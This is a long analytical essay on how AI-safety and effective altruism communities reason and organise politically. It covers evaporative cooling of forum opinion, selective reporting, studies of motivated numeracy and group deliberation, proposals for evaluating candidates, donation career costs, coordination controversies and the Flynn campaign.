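Suppose a forum has 100 members. Half of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and half at 50%, so the average is 30%. The forum takes up campaigning, and 25 of the less worried members get tired of it and leave. The average among the remaining 75 is about 37%, though nobody has changed their mind. If 25 activists who put the risk at 90% then join, the average rises to 50%. Someone who surveyed the forum before and after could easily think its members had seen alarming new evidence.

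Yudkowsky thought groups can become more extreme by losing their moderates, because sceptical members are the first to get fed up and leave. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), he compared this to cooling a trapped gas by letting out the fastest atoms, which carry off more than their share of the energy. When sceptics leave, the undecided members who remain may also change their minds, since they hear only one side.

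Yudkowsky had seen something like this on a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human abilities. A small group of social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them quit and most of the others stopped posting, which moved the list well to the left. He doubted that anyone had planned it. According to a commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example*, Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier, in a book arguing that much apparently irrational behaviour is rational.

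Yudkowsky's other evidence has not held up so well. One of his cases, in explaining why cults supposedly come back stronger after a prophecy fails, was a group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to rescue its members from a flood in December 1954. Psychologists who had infiltrated the group reported in a famous book that believers became more committed when no saucers came. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly unsealed archives to show that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its members soon gave up the prophecy. Kelly also points out that cults that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than those that disappear.

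The same arithmetic applies outside cults, but the result depends on who leaves. If 25 of the more worried members had left instead, perhaps to work for PauseAI, the average would have fallen from 30% to about 23%. Sending activists elsewhere to protect LessWrong might therefore remove some of its most alarmed members, which would distort the forum's opinions in the other direction.

A forum's members can't easily tell whether it is driving away people who disagree with them. In the comments on *Our current big stupid*, one critic reported hearing from professors of computer science and philosophy that people with opposing views had tried posting on LessWrong, been downvoted and quit. Others asked for links and replied that some of the site's highest-rated posts disagreed with the majority. But one of them admitted that members wouldn't notice if the site filtered out dissenters well enough.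 LessWrong could learn more by surveying its members' estimates every year and checking whether those who later left had given different estimates from those who stayed.

Yudkowsky advised tolerating dissenters and expelling someone only well after it seems justified, because each expulsion makes the next most unusual member the new oddball. He also thought articulate trolls could be useful because they make milder critics look reasonable, but he conceded that this theory of moderation might not have served him well.

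### What people leave out

Members who stay can also mislead one another without lying. Suppose a reader gives some claim a 50% chance of being true, and there are ten relevant findings. Five each double the odds in its favour, and five each halve them. After seeing all ten, the reader is back at 50%. But if a campaigner mentions only the five favourable findings, the odds go from 1:1 to 32:1, and the reader ends up about 97% sure.

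Zack Davis examined this problem in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), using the example of a coin that favours either heads or tails and lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they picked those three flips without regard to the results, there is an 89% chance that the coin favours heads. But if they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is about 6%.

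Selective reporting does the most damage when readers don't expect it. People discount a campaign leaflet because they know its purpose. On LessWrong, they expect writers to mention the evidence against their own side, so the same one-sided argument would mislead them more. This is a good reason to keep campaign material clearly separate from evaluation, even if the same people write both.

Davis worried less about liars than about honest people who all face the same pressure. In a second model, a city belongs to the Greens. A third of all facts seem to help the Greens, a third seem to help their rivals, the Blues, and a third help neither. Anyone who reports more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones starts to lose friends and promotions. Davis then took a decision with nine relevant facts and scored public debate by how evenly people discussed them. Full discussion scores 3.17,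 and a debate among pure Green partisans scores 2.58. People who stay within the limit score 3.03, because each can mention a different Blue fact.

Davis warned readers to be sceptical of these made-up assumptions. A reader who announced that the post had been curated also doubted that the scores captured the harm, because losing every fact on one side is surely worse than losing the same number of facts at random.

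Davis's remedy was for people to say what they leave out, so that others can correct for it. Raemon tried this in the comments, writing that he generally avoided national political issues online, especially gender and social justice, unless they mattered to effective altruism or to him personally. But he thought such a statement would soon go out of date, since a new subject might become controversial, and that announcing your silence about a subject just as it becomes controversial could be risky. A year later he added that he had meant to publish some controversial opinions to get into the habit, but hadn't got around to it.

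### Whom people won't criticise

Raemon thought the hardest thing to speak freely about was which people and organisations in one's own community deserve money and prestige. His post *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* describes what he calls mutual reputation alliances, in which people tacitly agree to recommend each other and not say bad things about each other.

These alliances make praise worthless as evidence. Suppose an honest colleague is twice as likely to recommend a trustworthy candidate as an untrustworthy one. Five independent recommendations from such colleagues would raise a donor's confidence in the candidate from 50% to 97%. If the five are allies who would recommend the candidate either way, the donor learns nothing from them but may feel just as sure.

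Anyone who funds politicians needs to know whether a candidate will keep a promise once it becomes inconvenient. The best judges have usually worked with the candidate. Many are allies, and others keep quiet because powerful people can retaliate, for instance by suing, so they may talk only if nobody can trace the information to them. Raemon expected the pressure to keep quiet to spread from politicians to the people who raise money for them, and then to the rest of the community. Someone who has persuaded a source to talk doesn't want the source to regret it, and so becomes less willing to question the campaign's story.

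Raemon had felt some of this himself. A few years before giving to Bores, he had donated to Carrick Flynn, a candidate from the effective altruism movement, mainly because he kept hearing that it would be good to have an effective altruist in office. He had nothing in particular against Flynn, but he felt uneasy about the reasoning and wouldn't have defended the donation in public. FTX money was plentiful then, and he heard people remark that you could get some just by saying you cared about the right causes.

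### Does politics make clever people worse?

Raemon's story is about one donor and Davis's cities are imaginary, but psychologists have tested directly whether politics makes people worse at interpreting evidence. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a table of results from an invented study. Some had to work out whether a skin cream made rashes better or worse, and others whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns went with more crime or less.

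*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control goes with rising crime. But crime was less likely to rise in cities with gun control (about 75% of them) than in cities without it (about 84%).

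In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people got the answer wrong. Numerate people did much better than less numerate people on the skin cream question, whatever their politics. On the gun question, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their side. People who scored seven out of nine on the numeracy test were an estimated 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it contradicted their side. For people who scored three, the estimated gap was 25 points.

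The study's explanation is that one citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on policy, but someone who disagrees with their group can lose friends and standing. People therefore have more reason to agree with their group than to be right, and clever people are better at finding ways to agree. LessWrong's members are presumably more numerate than average, so if this is right, political arguments might make them more partisan than other people, and training in statistics wouldn't help.

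A larger study found otherwise. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and published their analysis plan beforehand. They used the same numbers as the original but divided participants among five topics: guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. Supporters of the original finding had blamed earlier failed replications on unrepresentative samples, so the researchers first got one of the original authors to agree that their sample was representative enough.

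In Stagnaro and colleagues' study, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On guns, the less numerate half showed a larger bias (19 points) than the more numerate half (about 2 points), although the difference could have been chance. This study is stronger evidence than the original because of its size, its sample and its published plan. So politics does seem to bias how people read data, but there is little reason to think it biases numerate people more.

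The way data is presented also affects bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used the same kind of table to ask whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism. Participants saw the problem twice, the second time with help. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but supplying the percentages reduced it a lot. Telling a forum's members to reason better may therefore achieve less than getting writers to include percentages such as "75% against 84%" in their posts.

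### What happens when people talk

The people in these experiments worked alone and could not correct one another. Studies of groups have reached different conclusions. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe a 2005 experiment in Colorado. They put 63 people into small groups, some made up of residents of liberal Boulder and others of conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on a position. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussions.

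The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also agreed more with one another afterward, even in their private answers. This didn't require anyone to hide anything, because six people who lean the same way mostly know arguments for their own side. A member who listens to the other five is in much the same position as the reader who saw only five of the ten findings.

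*America in One Room*, an event held in Texas in September 2019, had the opposite result. James Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the country for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The voters met in politically mixed groups with trained moderators, had balanced briefing papers and could question experts from both sides. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to like each other more, compared with a control group that stayed at home.

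Politically mixed groups can also produce better work. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and estimated editors' politics from how much they worked on liberal or conservative subjects. Articles edited by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives tended to be higher quality than those edited by like-minded people, most clearly for articles about politics. The mixed teams had longer arguments and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. The researchers didn't assign editors to articles, so some of the difference may come from which articles attract both sides.

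The most obvious difference is that the Colorado groups were like-minded and the others were mixed. But the Texas event also had moderators, experts and briefing papers, and its organisers didn't ask groups to reach a joint position. We can't tell how much each difference contributed. Wikipedia's rules about neutrality and sources give opposing editors something to appeal to besides their own opinions.

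A forum can copy the rules and moderation more easily than the mix of people. LessWrong already has some of that mix on AI policy, since its members disagree widely about the danger, but it may have much less on party politics. The evidence therefore favours discussing AI policy on the forums more than discussing elections there. It also suggests that moderators should worry about losing dissenters as much as about rudeness, because a forum becomes more like the groups in Boulder as its dissenters leave, even if it stays polite.

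### What silence hides

People who want more political discussion can use Davis's argument too. Davis was writing about people who leave out true things because they sound political, and a forum that avoids politics does the same. If robo was right that the field had neglected regulation for a decade, avoiding politics left its list of options badly incomplete.

The surprise over the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid is a more recent example. Before the 2024 election, one member of the EA Forum spent an hour or two on the subject and predicted that the United States would spend about $16 billion more on international aid over the next presidential term if Kamala Harris won than if she lost. The member didn't foresee the particular cuts that followed but had the direction right, and anyone could have made the same forecast with as little effort. The member suggested that with some preparation, aid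 organisations might have kept more of PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, running, but wasn't sure how much difference preparation would have made.

If a forum keeps elections off its front page but tells readers so, as Davis recommended, they at least know to look elsewhere for political news. The habit robo complained about was harder to correct for, because people who thought regulation was gauche didn't say they were ignoring it.

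### Raemon's political bloc

Raemon defined a political bloc as a system that coordinates many people to achieve a political outcome. Private donor networks had already raised a lot of money for candidates, and he proposed ways to keep those networks honest. He expected them to continue supporting ordinary Democrats and Republicans.

His main idea was to have some people evaluate candidates and others rally support for them. He thought rallying takes a different skill, and often a mindset that makes it harder to judge fairly. The evaluators would look into candidates privately while a campaign was still trying to avoid its opponents' attention, and publish their findings afterwards. They would distinguish what they had observed from what they inferred. They would report on each cause separately, so that a donor who cared about AI but not about veganism could tell which candidates to support.

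Raemon suggested standards of different strengths for judging candidates. The best candidates have taken a stand on principle that cost them politically, have got a useful bill passed and have no history of ruthless behaviour. A weaker sign is that they have said publicly that they want to reduce the risk, because people can at least hold them to it. At a minimum, they should make sense in private and be qualified for the office, ideally with the backing of someone who has a record of spotting frauds. Raemon didn't trust Bores's supporters to have noticed any problem with Bores's character, but still gave $7,000 because Bores had got an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, through the New York legislature and others had analysed how much the money would help.

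Evaluators would watch the bloc as well as the candidates, since the bloc might become an ordinary political bloc with a nice label through a series of small compromises. Raemon didn't want the evaluators to form an organisation, because colleagues who share a reputation feel pressure not to endanger it. He also proposed public prediction markets, where people bet on whether a politician will keep a particular promise. An evaluator who had often been right could then ask donors to trust a judgement based on private information.

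One commenter asked who would watch the evaluators, arguing that no system can check everyone forever, so at some point it has to rely on a culture in which people really hold the right values. Raemon answered that evaluators would publish their work, readers would check samples of it, and almost anyone could become an evaluator. This wouldn't be perfect, but it only had to be good enough to make larger donations worthwhile. The commenter then realised that Raemon was assuming a reasonably sane community, and Raemon agreed. His plan is therefore a way to protect good judgement that already exists, and would be much weaker if evaporative cooling had already removed the people who check.

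Others doubted that the standards would work, because a legislator in the minority party may be unable to pass any bill, however sincere or skilful. Another commenter thought politicians suffer little for breaking public promises. Someone replied with the example of Britain's Liberal Democrats, who promised before the 2010 election to oppose higher university fees, then joined a government that tripled them. The party fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election. The same person admitted that voters might have been angrier about the government's spending cuts. University fees also affected millions of families directly, while few voters would notice a broken promise about AI.

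Raemon had no complete answer to the threat of libel suits. An evaluator might be sued for calling a candidate a sociopath, or perhaps for running a prediction market on whether the candidate had broken a promise. A rich organisation could pay for a defence, but its money would also give people more reason to sue it. A commenter suggested that one organisation should hold the money for legal costs while others made the risky statements. Raemon preferred a loose collection of individuals and very small groups, backed by donors committed to the whole project, and said evaluators would need courage in any case.

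The hardest objection was that people can share high standards of reasoning and still want incompatible things. One group's idea of a successful future with AI might be another's catastrophe, and the two groups might not even agree on a pause if its terms favoured one of those futures. The commenter who raised this asked Wiener's supporters whether they would give money to a group that proudly endorsed a Republican with an equally good record on AI safety but otherwise opposite politics. Raemon said elsewhere in the discussion that he knew many people with roughly similar political goals. That may be enough to start a bloc, but people who already agree on most things are also the easiest to lead astray together, as the groups in Colorado were.

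Publishing the evaluations afterwards would also mean that donors learned what the evaluators had told insiders only once their money was gone. Raemon answers that a bloc has to last for many elections, so donors can use what they learn the next time. This answer works better for people who expect AI to take decades than for those who think the next election or two will decide the outcome.

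## Should strategy be discussed in public?

Raemon wanted evaluators to start their work privately because a campaign's rivals can also read LessWrong. If rivals learn early which candidate is about to receive money, they can raise more money themselves or attack the candidate first. Policy arguments need less protection, since an essay on whether a law would work is just as good after an opponent has read it. But an opponent who sees a list of undecided legislators can call them first.

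### Private networks

The fundraising that prompted Raemon's post mostly happened off the forums. Over the previous year, organisers got hundreds of people to donate to political candidates and raised a lot of money. They circulated Google Docs that made the case for giving, and sent direct messages by hand to thousands of people in their social networks.

Many readers thought Raemon's post was about a political operation that might exist one day. He explained in the comments that one already existed and was pretty competent. The networks' low profile had therefore hidden them from many of the forum's own members, leaving those members unable to criticise the networks' plans.

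People who work in policy have another reason for privacy. In the 2025 thread on governance, the participant who suggested a separate policy forum thought hostile outsiders could use specialists' comments on LessWrong against them. Another participant worried that policy people on a separate forum would get no technical advice. A lawyer in the thread had already seen experts who lacked technical knowledge. At a meeting about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the lawyer asked about incentives for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and most of the experts there had never heard of it.

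### What a donation can cost

Donations to US candidates are public, and people look them up. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* had done so just to see whom powerful people in the field were supporting.

*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an October 2025 LessWrong post, tries to estimate how much donations damage a career, based on conversations with experts and people who have been through government hiring. The damage depends heavily on the job. About 4,000 federal posts are political appointments, and the president's staff look for loyalty when filling them. The writer had heard of someone who lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier.

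Most of the rest, about 2.4 million, are civil service jobs, where screening people by party is illegal. The writer suspected that the Trump administration sometimes did it anyway, though not systematically, and guessed that giving Democrats more than $10,000 made these jobs about 20% harder to get. Donations seemed to matter little for technical jobs below leadership level. Giving to both parties doesn't make a person neutral. A former Democratic donor might need to give Republicans about five times what they gave Democrats and have a good story about their change of heart.

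These are one person's guesses, and the $25 story is secondhand. But *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, also on the EA Forum, reports similar warnings from several people in AI governance. They had seen others rule themselves out of policy jobs with donations of under $10. Campaigns only have to name donors who give more than $200 in total, but online platforms such as ActBlue, which handles most small donations to Democrats, report every donation.

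The LessWrong writer wanted technical people to donate more and policy people to donate less, and advised anyone planning to give under $500 a year not to donate. People who might suit a job in a Republican administration can take a quiz, which awards four points for a security clearance and deducts one for having worked somewhere "doomer-coded". The writer advised those who score 11 or more to stop giving to Democrats, but expected that only one to five very senior technical people would ever need to take such a job, so most researchers could donate without worrying. Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared *Considerations around career costs of political donations* on the EA Forum, thought the good done by large donations strongly outweighed the personal downside for almost everyone. He suggested that anyone thinking of giving Democrats less than $1,000 consider giving either nothing or more.

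Moving the discussion off the forums wouldn't reduce this risk, because the records come from official filings. But it might make people's ties to effective altruism or AI safety less public, since a forum account in a person's own name can easily reveal them. The writer thought that such a public association could be a bigger obstacle to a government job than party affiliation, and that this had been true under Biden as well.

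In a discussion of the post, one person doubted that anyone outside politics would ever suffer for giving $3,500 to a few candidates who care about AI safety. In autumn 2026, a newspaper used such a person's donation against them, though only as a small part of a much larger accusation.

### The Stanford Review's case

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. Its account began with the Hugging Face hack, disclosed on 21 July. A week later, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for a slowdown in automated AI development. On 26 August METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety lab Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the hack. Coxon resigned on 8 September. Four days later Dario Amodei,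 Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in an essay that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed within hours.

The newspaper then documented links between the people involved, including a marriage and past romances. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the letter. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler donated in April to a political committee funded mostly by a group that gets most of its money from Anthropic. Encode has received grants from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The founders of METR and Redwood both opened EA Forum accounts in 2014, and the three people who wrote the investigation had all worked with groups tied to effective altruism.

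Readers can check many of these links, but they are weak evidence of a plan. Effective altruists and LessWrong's members helped create the field, so many of its senior people would have such ties anyway. If 80% do, a reporter who looks into six of them will find ties for all six about a quarter of the time, even if the six have never coordinated. The sequence of events adds little evidence, because a frightening hack could easily lead to a letter, an investigation and a resignation without anyone arranging all three. The article itself describes the hack as a standalone incident.

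The evidence about Coxon's announcement is stronger. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people shared the post within 15 minutes, including Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*. Someone had plainly told the Journal beforehand, and probably some of the people who shared the post. But people routinely brief a newspaper before an announcement, and a plan for one evening is much smaller than one that includes an employees' letter, a technical report and four chief executives. In the partisan newsletter *Follow the Power*, amuseonx made a similar argument from the timing and Tallinn's grants, but conceded that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

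The Stanford Review quotes no reply from anyone it names, but others had already answered similar accusations. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no fake grassroots campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day, because the AI industry would have a better image if one could. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander answers the claim that AI companies invented the danger for profit by pointing out that researchers without company ties are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, long before he started a company. These replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but they don't settle whether anyone coordinated the publicity, since sincere people also plan announcements.

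Reporters who aren't trying to expose a plot use the same sources. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (May 2026) used federal records to count 302 donations by Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and pointed to LessWrong threads urging support for the same candidates. The article originally said that LessWrong posts recommended campaign donations as a way to avoid tax. The writer of the linked post commented that this was wrong about both the post and the law, and doubted that the post was relevant, since it was about giving to advocacy organisations rather than campaigns. Transformer corrected the article, then corrected it again after the writer found a mistake in the correction. Because the post was public, Transformer could misreport it in a way that embarrassed donors, but the writer could also prove the error to anyone who followed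 the link.

### When people find out

Coxon's case also shows that people can face questions when they keep their coordination quiet. He told the Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organisations to promote his announcement before posting it. The blogger Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, noticed that this denial was narrow and asked whether he had worked with individuals, or with organisations afterwards.

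Later in September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with Coxon as the post spread. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires had spoken to two people who knew about the arrangement and had seen an email in which the firm tried to book him an interview for 9 September. The firm has also worked with Yudkowsky and MIRI. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile retelling, adds that the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's publicity, and that Coxon had acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

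On 9 September, a Fox News presenter had asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward. He replied, "Not at all." If Pirate Wires is right, that answer is hard to defend, though his statement to the Post could still be accurate. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires. Hiring a publicist isn't shameful, and Pirate Wires didn't dispute his warning about AI, but critics had a story because he appeared to have denied getting help.

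A protest group called Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026, attracted similar suspicion. It was recruiting organisers at $2,000 a week for student walkouts at more than 100 colleges, but its website named no donors. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* linked it to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, through an announcement to the effective altruism community that said Irreplaceable had come from the center. Telling insiders about a connection that the group's website left out is probably worse than telling everyone or no one, because it looks as if the group meant to deceive the students.

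Openness wouldn't end such accusations. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) described the movement's funding of AI advisers in Washington as infiltration. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Critics like these will use whatever they find, but people who haven't made up their minds may care whether a group disclosed its links or a reporter uncovered them.

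Large groups are also bad at keeping secrets. If an organiser messages 1,000 people and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of showing the message to a reporter, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, compared with 1% for ten people. An industry campaign became public this way in 2026. Build American AI, a group allied with the industry's main super PAC (a political group that can spend without limit but can't coordinate with campaigns), was having influencers recruited to warn about Chinese AI, for fees such as $5,000 a video. A marketing agency made the offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and she wrote about it in WIRED.

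Smaller private groups can keep a secret for longer, but they also mislead people by making their members' views look independent. In Semafor's *The group chats that changed America*, about chats among technology leaders, the writer Thomas Chatterton Williams observed that outsiders would think everyone was reaching the same conclusions independently. Likewise, if ten members of a private network post in favour of a candidate, LessWrong's readers may mistake arguments from one shared Google Doc for ten separate opinions.

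### Blunt speech

A group that wants to avoid looking like a conspiracy can say in public exactly what it says in private. MIRI adopted roughly this approach in 2024. It argued that many other organisations were already building coalitions and trading favours, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened their views in public. MIRI thought it could do more good by being candid. It also believed that audiences are tired of ordinary political talk and notice when someone is manipulating them. Most importantly, it thought that only the full message could motivate governments to take steps as drastic as the ones it wanted.

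One commenter wasn't persuaded that MIRI had weighed the drawbacks. MIRI had acknowledged that blunt speakers might lose invitations in the short term, but the commenter worried more about active harm, such as a backlash or AI becoming a partisan issue. Experts in Washington who recommend caution presumably do so despite knowing that audiences discount political talk.

A reply on MIRI's behalf argued that slowly building connections and trying to look normal is a strategy for ordinary issues, whereas AI risk is counterintuitive, isn't yet very partisan, and seems to require several countries to act unusually fast. The commenter answered that the lack of partisanship was a reason to be more careful, and doubted that AI risk was so counterintuitive, since films had conveyed the idea for years.

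They disagreed mainly about how bad the situation already was. The commenter expected AI to take longer to develop, thought the danger was lower and had more faith in governments, and so considered a strategy with very uncertain results a bad gamble. Suppose careful diplomacy has a 10% chance of producing an adequate treaty, while blunt speech has a 20% chance of producing one and a 30% chance of wrecking relations with governments. Someone who thinks the world is almost certainly doomed without a treaty should speak bluntly, but wrecking those relations would be a much greater loss to someone who expects governments to manage the danger, however imperfectly.

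### Candour and tact

LessWrong's members expect one another to say what is true even when it does social harm. In the 2025 thread, one participant argued that this norm makes the site useless for political work, because politics requires some deception, or at least keeping quiet about inconvenient evidence. The participant added that a strategy written there would let the targets of the deception read its "source code", and that anyone doing political outreach should read LessWrong but never comment under their real name.

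Another participant replied that effective politics doesn't need deception, which often backfires. The first participant then argued that even MIRI leaves things out. It talks much more about a halt to AI development, which everyone can understand, than about which values a superintelligence should have, which is harder to explain and more divisive. The participant said that outsiders notice this and assume MIRI has sinister reasons. The participant didn't share that suspicion, but no longer believed that anyone could "just tell the truth", because every speaker has to choose which truths to mention and when.

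That is correct, but some omissions are worse than others. A campaigner who talks to a senator about a halt and leaves out the philosophy can answer honestly if the senator asks about it. By contrast, an EA Forum commenter wrote that when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, everyone should have joined in saying that AI would probably kill us all, and could have started to hedge once that had caught the public's attention and made a pause or a shutdown politically thinkable. This plan only works if the public doesn't know about it, but the commenter posted it publicly. An opponent could quote it for years as proof that effective altruists exaggerate on purpose.

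### What legislators did with the candid version

Some campaigners have tried telling legislators plainly that AI could kill everyone. ControlAI's first meetings with British lawmakers produced one signature on its extinction statement for every three held. Gabriel Alfour, who reported this, found that people in AI safety were very surprised to hear it. He and Connor Leahy, who has worked with him on the campaign, attribute such results to honesty. They say politicians can understand the argument and don't want to die either.

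Akash, who has worked on AI policy, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. A participant in the 2025 thread remembered Akash's account as less encouraging than ControlAI's, but still positive. According to thezvi, members of Congress asked Soares questions such as "How much time do we have?" when he went to Washington in September 2026. But the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation had just happened, so they might have listened to almost anyone.

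These accounts show that legislators don't usually turn campaigners away for speaking candidly, but not that candor works better than caution, because nobody made the cautious case to a comparable group of legislators. ControlAI could easily test this by splitting the lawmakers it hasn't yet contacted into two equal groups, emailing one about extinction and the other about safety standards, and comparing how many in each agree to meet and how many later support a bill.

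### Public reasons, private timing

People could also combine the two approaches. They would publish their reasons for supporting a law or a candidate. Their timing and targets most need secrecy, so they would keep those private while rivals could exploit them. Afterwards, they would disclose who had organised and paid for the work. Having to publish their real reasons would rule out the EA Forum commenter's plan to exaggerate now and hedge later.

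Coxon's announcement followed the first two steps. He gave his reasons in public, and the Journal had an interview ready. If he had told Fox News that friends and a publicist were helping, Pirate Wires would have had much less to reveal, and viewers could still have judged his argument.

Disclosure can give critics material, and much of the Stanford Review's came from grants, donations and accounts that were already public. It can also hurt participants who later want government jobs, so organisers need to tell people what will become public before they join. Keeping plans private has a different drawback, because a plan that only sympathisers have seen may contain mistakes that a hostile reader would have caught quickly. Organisers could reduce that problem by showing drafts to a few critics who agree to keep them private, and by publishing the general argument on a forum without the names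 and dates.

They would also need to set a disclosure date in advance, because the next election will always be a reason to wait. US campaigns have to report their donors on a fixed schedule. A donor network could publish its documents and the names of its organisers a month after each election, but not the names of people who had only received a message.

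## What happened when communities backed candidates?

Members of these communities have spent large sums supporting three Democratic candidates for the US House of Representatives. Carrick Flynn lost badly in Oregon in 2022. Alex Bores lost by much less in New York in June 2026, after a far more careful public argument for supporting him. Scott Wiener of California had the strongest political record of the three and depended least on donors who care about AI.

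### Flynn in Oregon

Flynn had set up the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, but he ran on preventing pandemics. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy's head of biosecurity grantmaking, a close friend of Flynn's, recommended him on the EA Forum in *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (2022). At the time, $5,800 was the most one person could give a candidate for the primary and general elections together.

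The post roughly estimated that if donors quickly supplied $1 million, Flynn would save 250 hours of fundraising, which might raise his chance of winning by two percentage points. On those numbers, people should donate if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million in donations. According to the post, this test was easy to pass, because even a 1-in-500 chance of eventually getting something like President Biden's $65 billion pandemic plan through Congress was worth over $100 million in expected spending.

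Several readers replied that they had given the maximum. One reader who followed elections closely warned that a newcomer with no name recognition was unlikely to win, while others put Flynn's chance at 20% to 50%. Habryka thought the post read like marketing and expected people to keep their criticisms to themselves, partly because the top comment asked everyone to think twice before writing things that local media might pick up. He later accepted that he had read that comment too harshly. But after the election, a donor who had also phoned voters for the campaign admitted hiding several concerns, including bad press from the start, for fear of hurting Flynn's chances.

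The appeal also broke the forum's rule about candidates, and moderators moved it to the personal blog about a day after a reader pointed this out. Readers couldn't tell how organised the enthusiasm was. In 2021, Rachel Shu wrote an EA Forum post about the value of small political donations. Shu later disclosed, in a comment on Kaufman's *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026), that the post was part of a coordinated strategy to prepare readers for an appeal like the one for Flynn.

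Effective altruists gave Flynn's campaign perhaps $900,000, by one member's estimate. Super PACs spent over $13 million supporting him, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). More than $11 million of this came from Protect Our Future, whose main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the nomination on 17 May, according to Ballotpedia's *Salinas wins Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th Congressional District* (2022). Flynn came second of nine, with about half as many votes.

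The main post-mortem on the EA Forum, *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* (2022), listed weaknesses that a better-prepared candidate could avoid. Carrick Flynn had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, had never held local office and had voted in just 2 of the previous 30 elections. Opponents and a local news outlet portrayed him as a tool of the cryptocurrency industry, which hurt him much more than his ties to effective altruism. The post still concluded that effective altruists could compete for seats in Congress.

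A Democratic organiser from the area replied that members had little idea how the campaign looked to voters. Despite constant advertising, people kept asking the organiser what Flynn had done. Federal records showed that Flynn had fewer than ten donations from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. The organiser thought members would have done more for pandemic prevention by using their money to approach Salinas. That July, *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* (2022) also argued for influencing existing politicians rather than electing effective altruists.

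The political writer Matthew Yglesias thought Flynn had been unlucky. He said a super PAC for Hispanic Democrats had backed Salinas because no other race that year gave it a realistic chance to add a member to Congress. Against a different opponent, the money behind Flynn might have met no opposing spending. Another commenter found it implausible that roughly $1.5 million of late spending had produced Salinas's lead of nearly two to one, and the size of the defeat makes that objection hard to answer.

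Members were also unhappy about advertisements they had no control over. Near the end of the campaign, Protect Our Future attacked Salinas as a drug company lobbyist. A member who checked the ad's citations found little evidence for this except that one of her 11 lobbying clients in 2014 was a company that manages prescription benefits, and that the company later gave her campaign $250. Several members called the ad misleading and said they didn't want to be associated with it.

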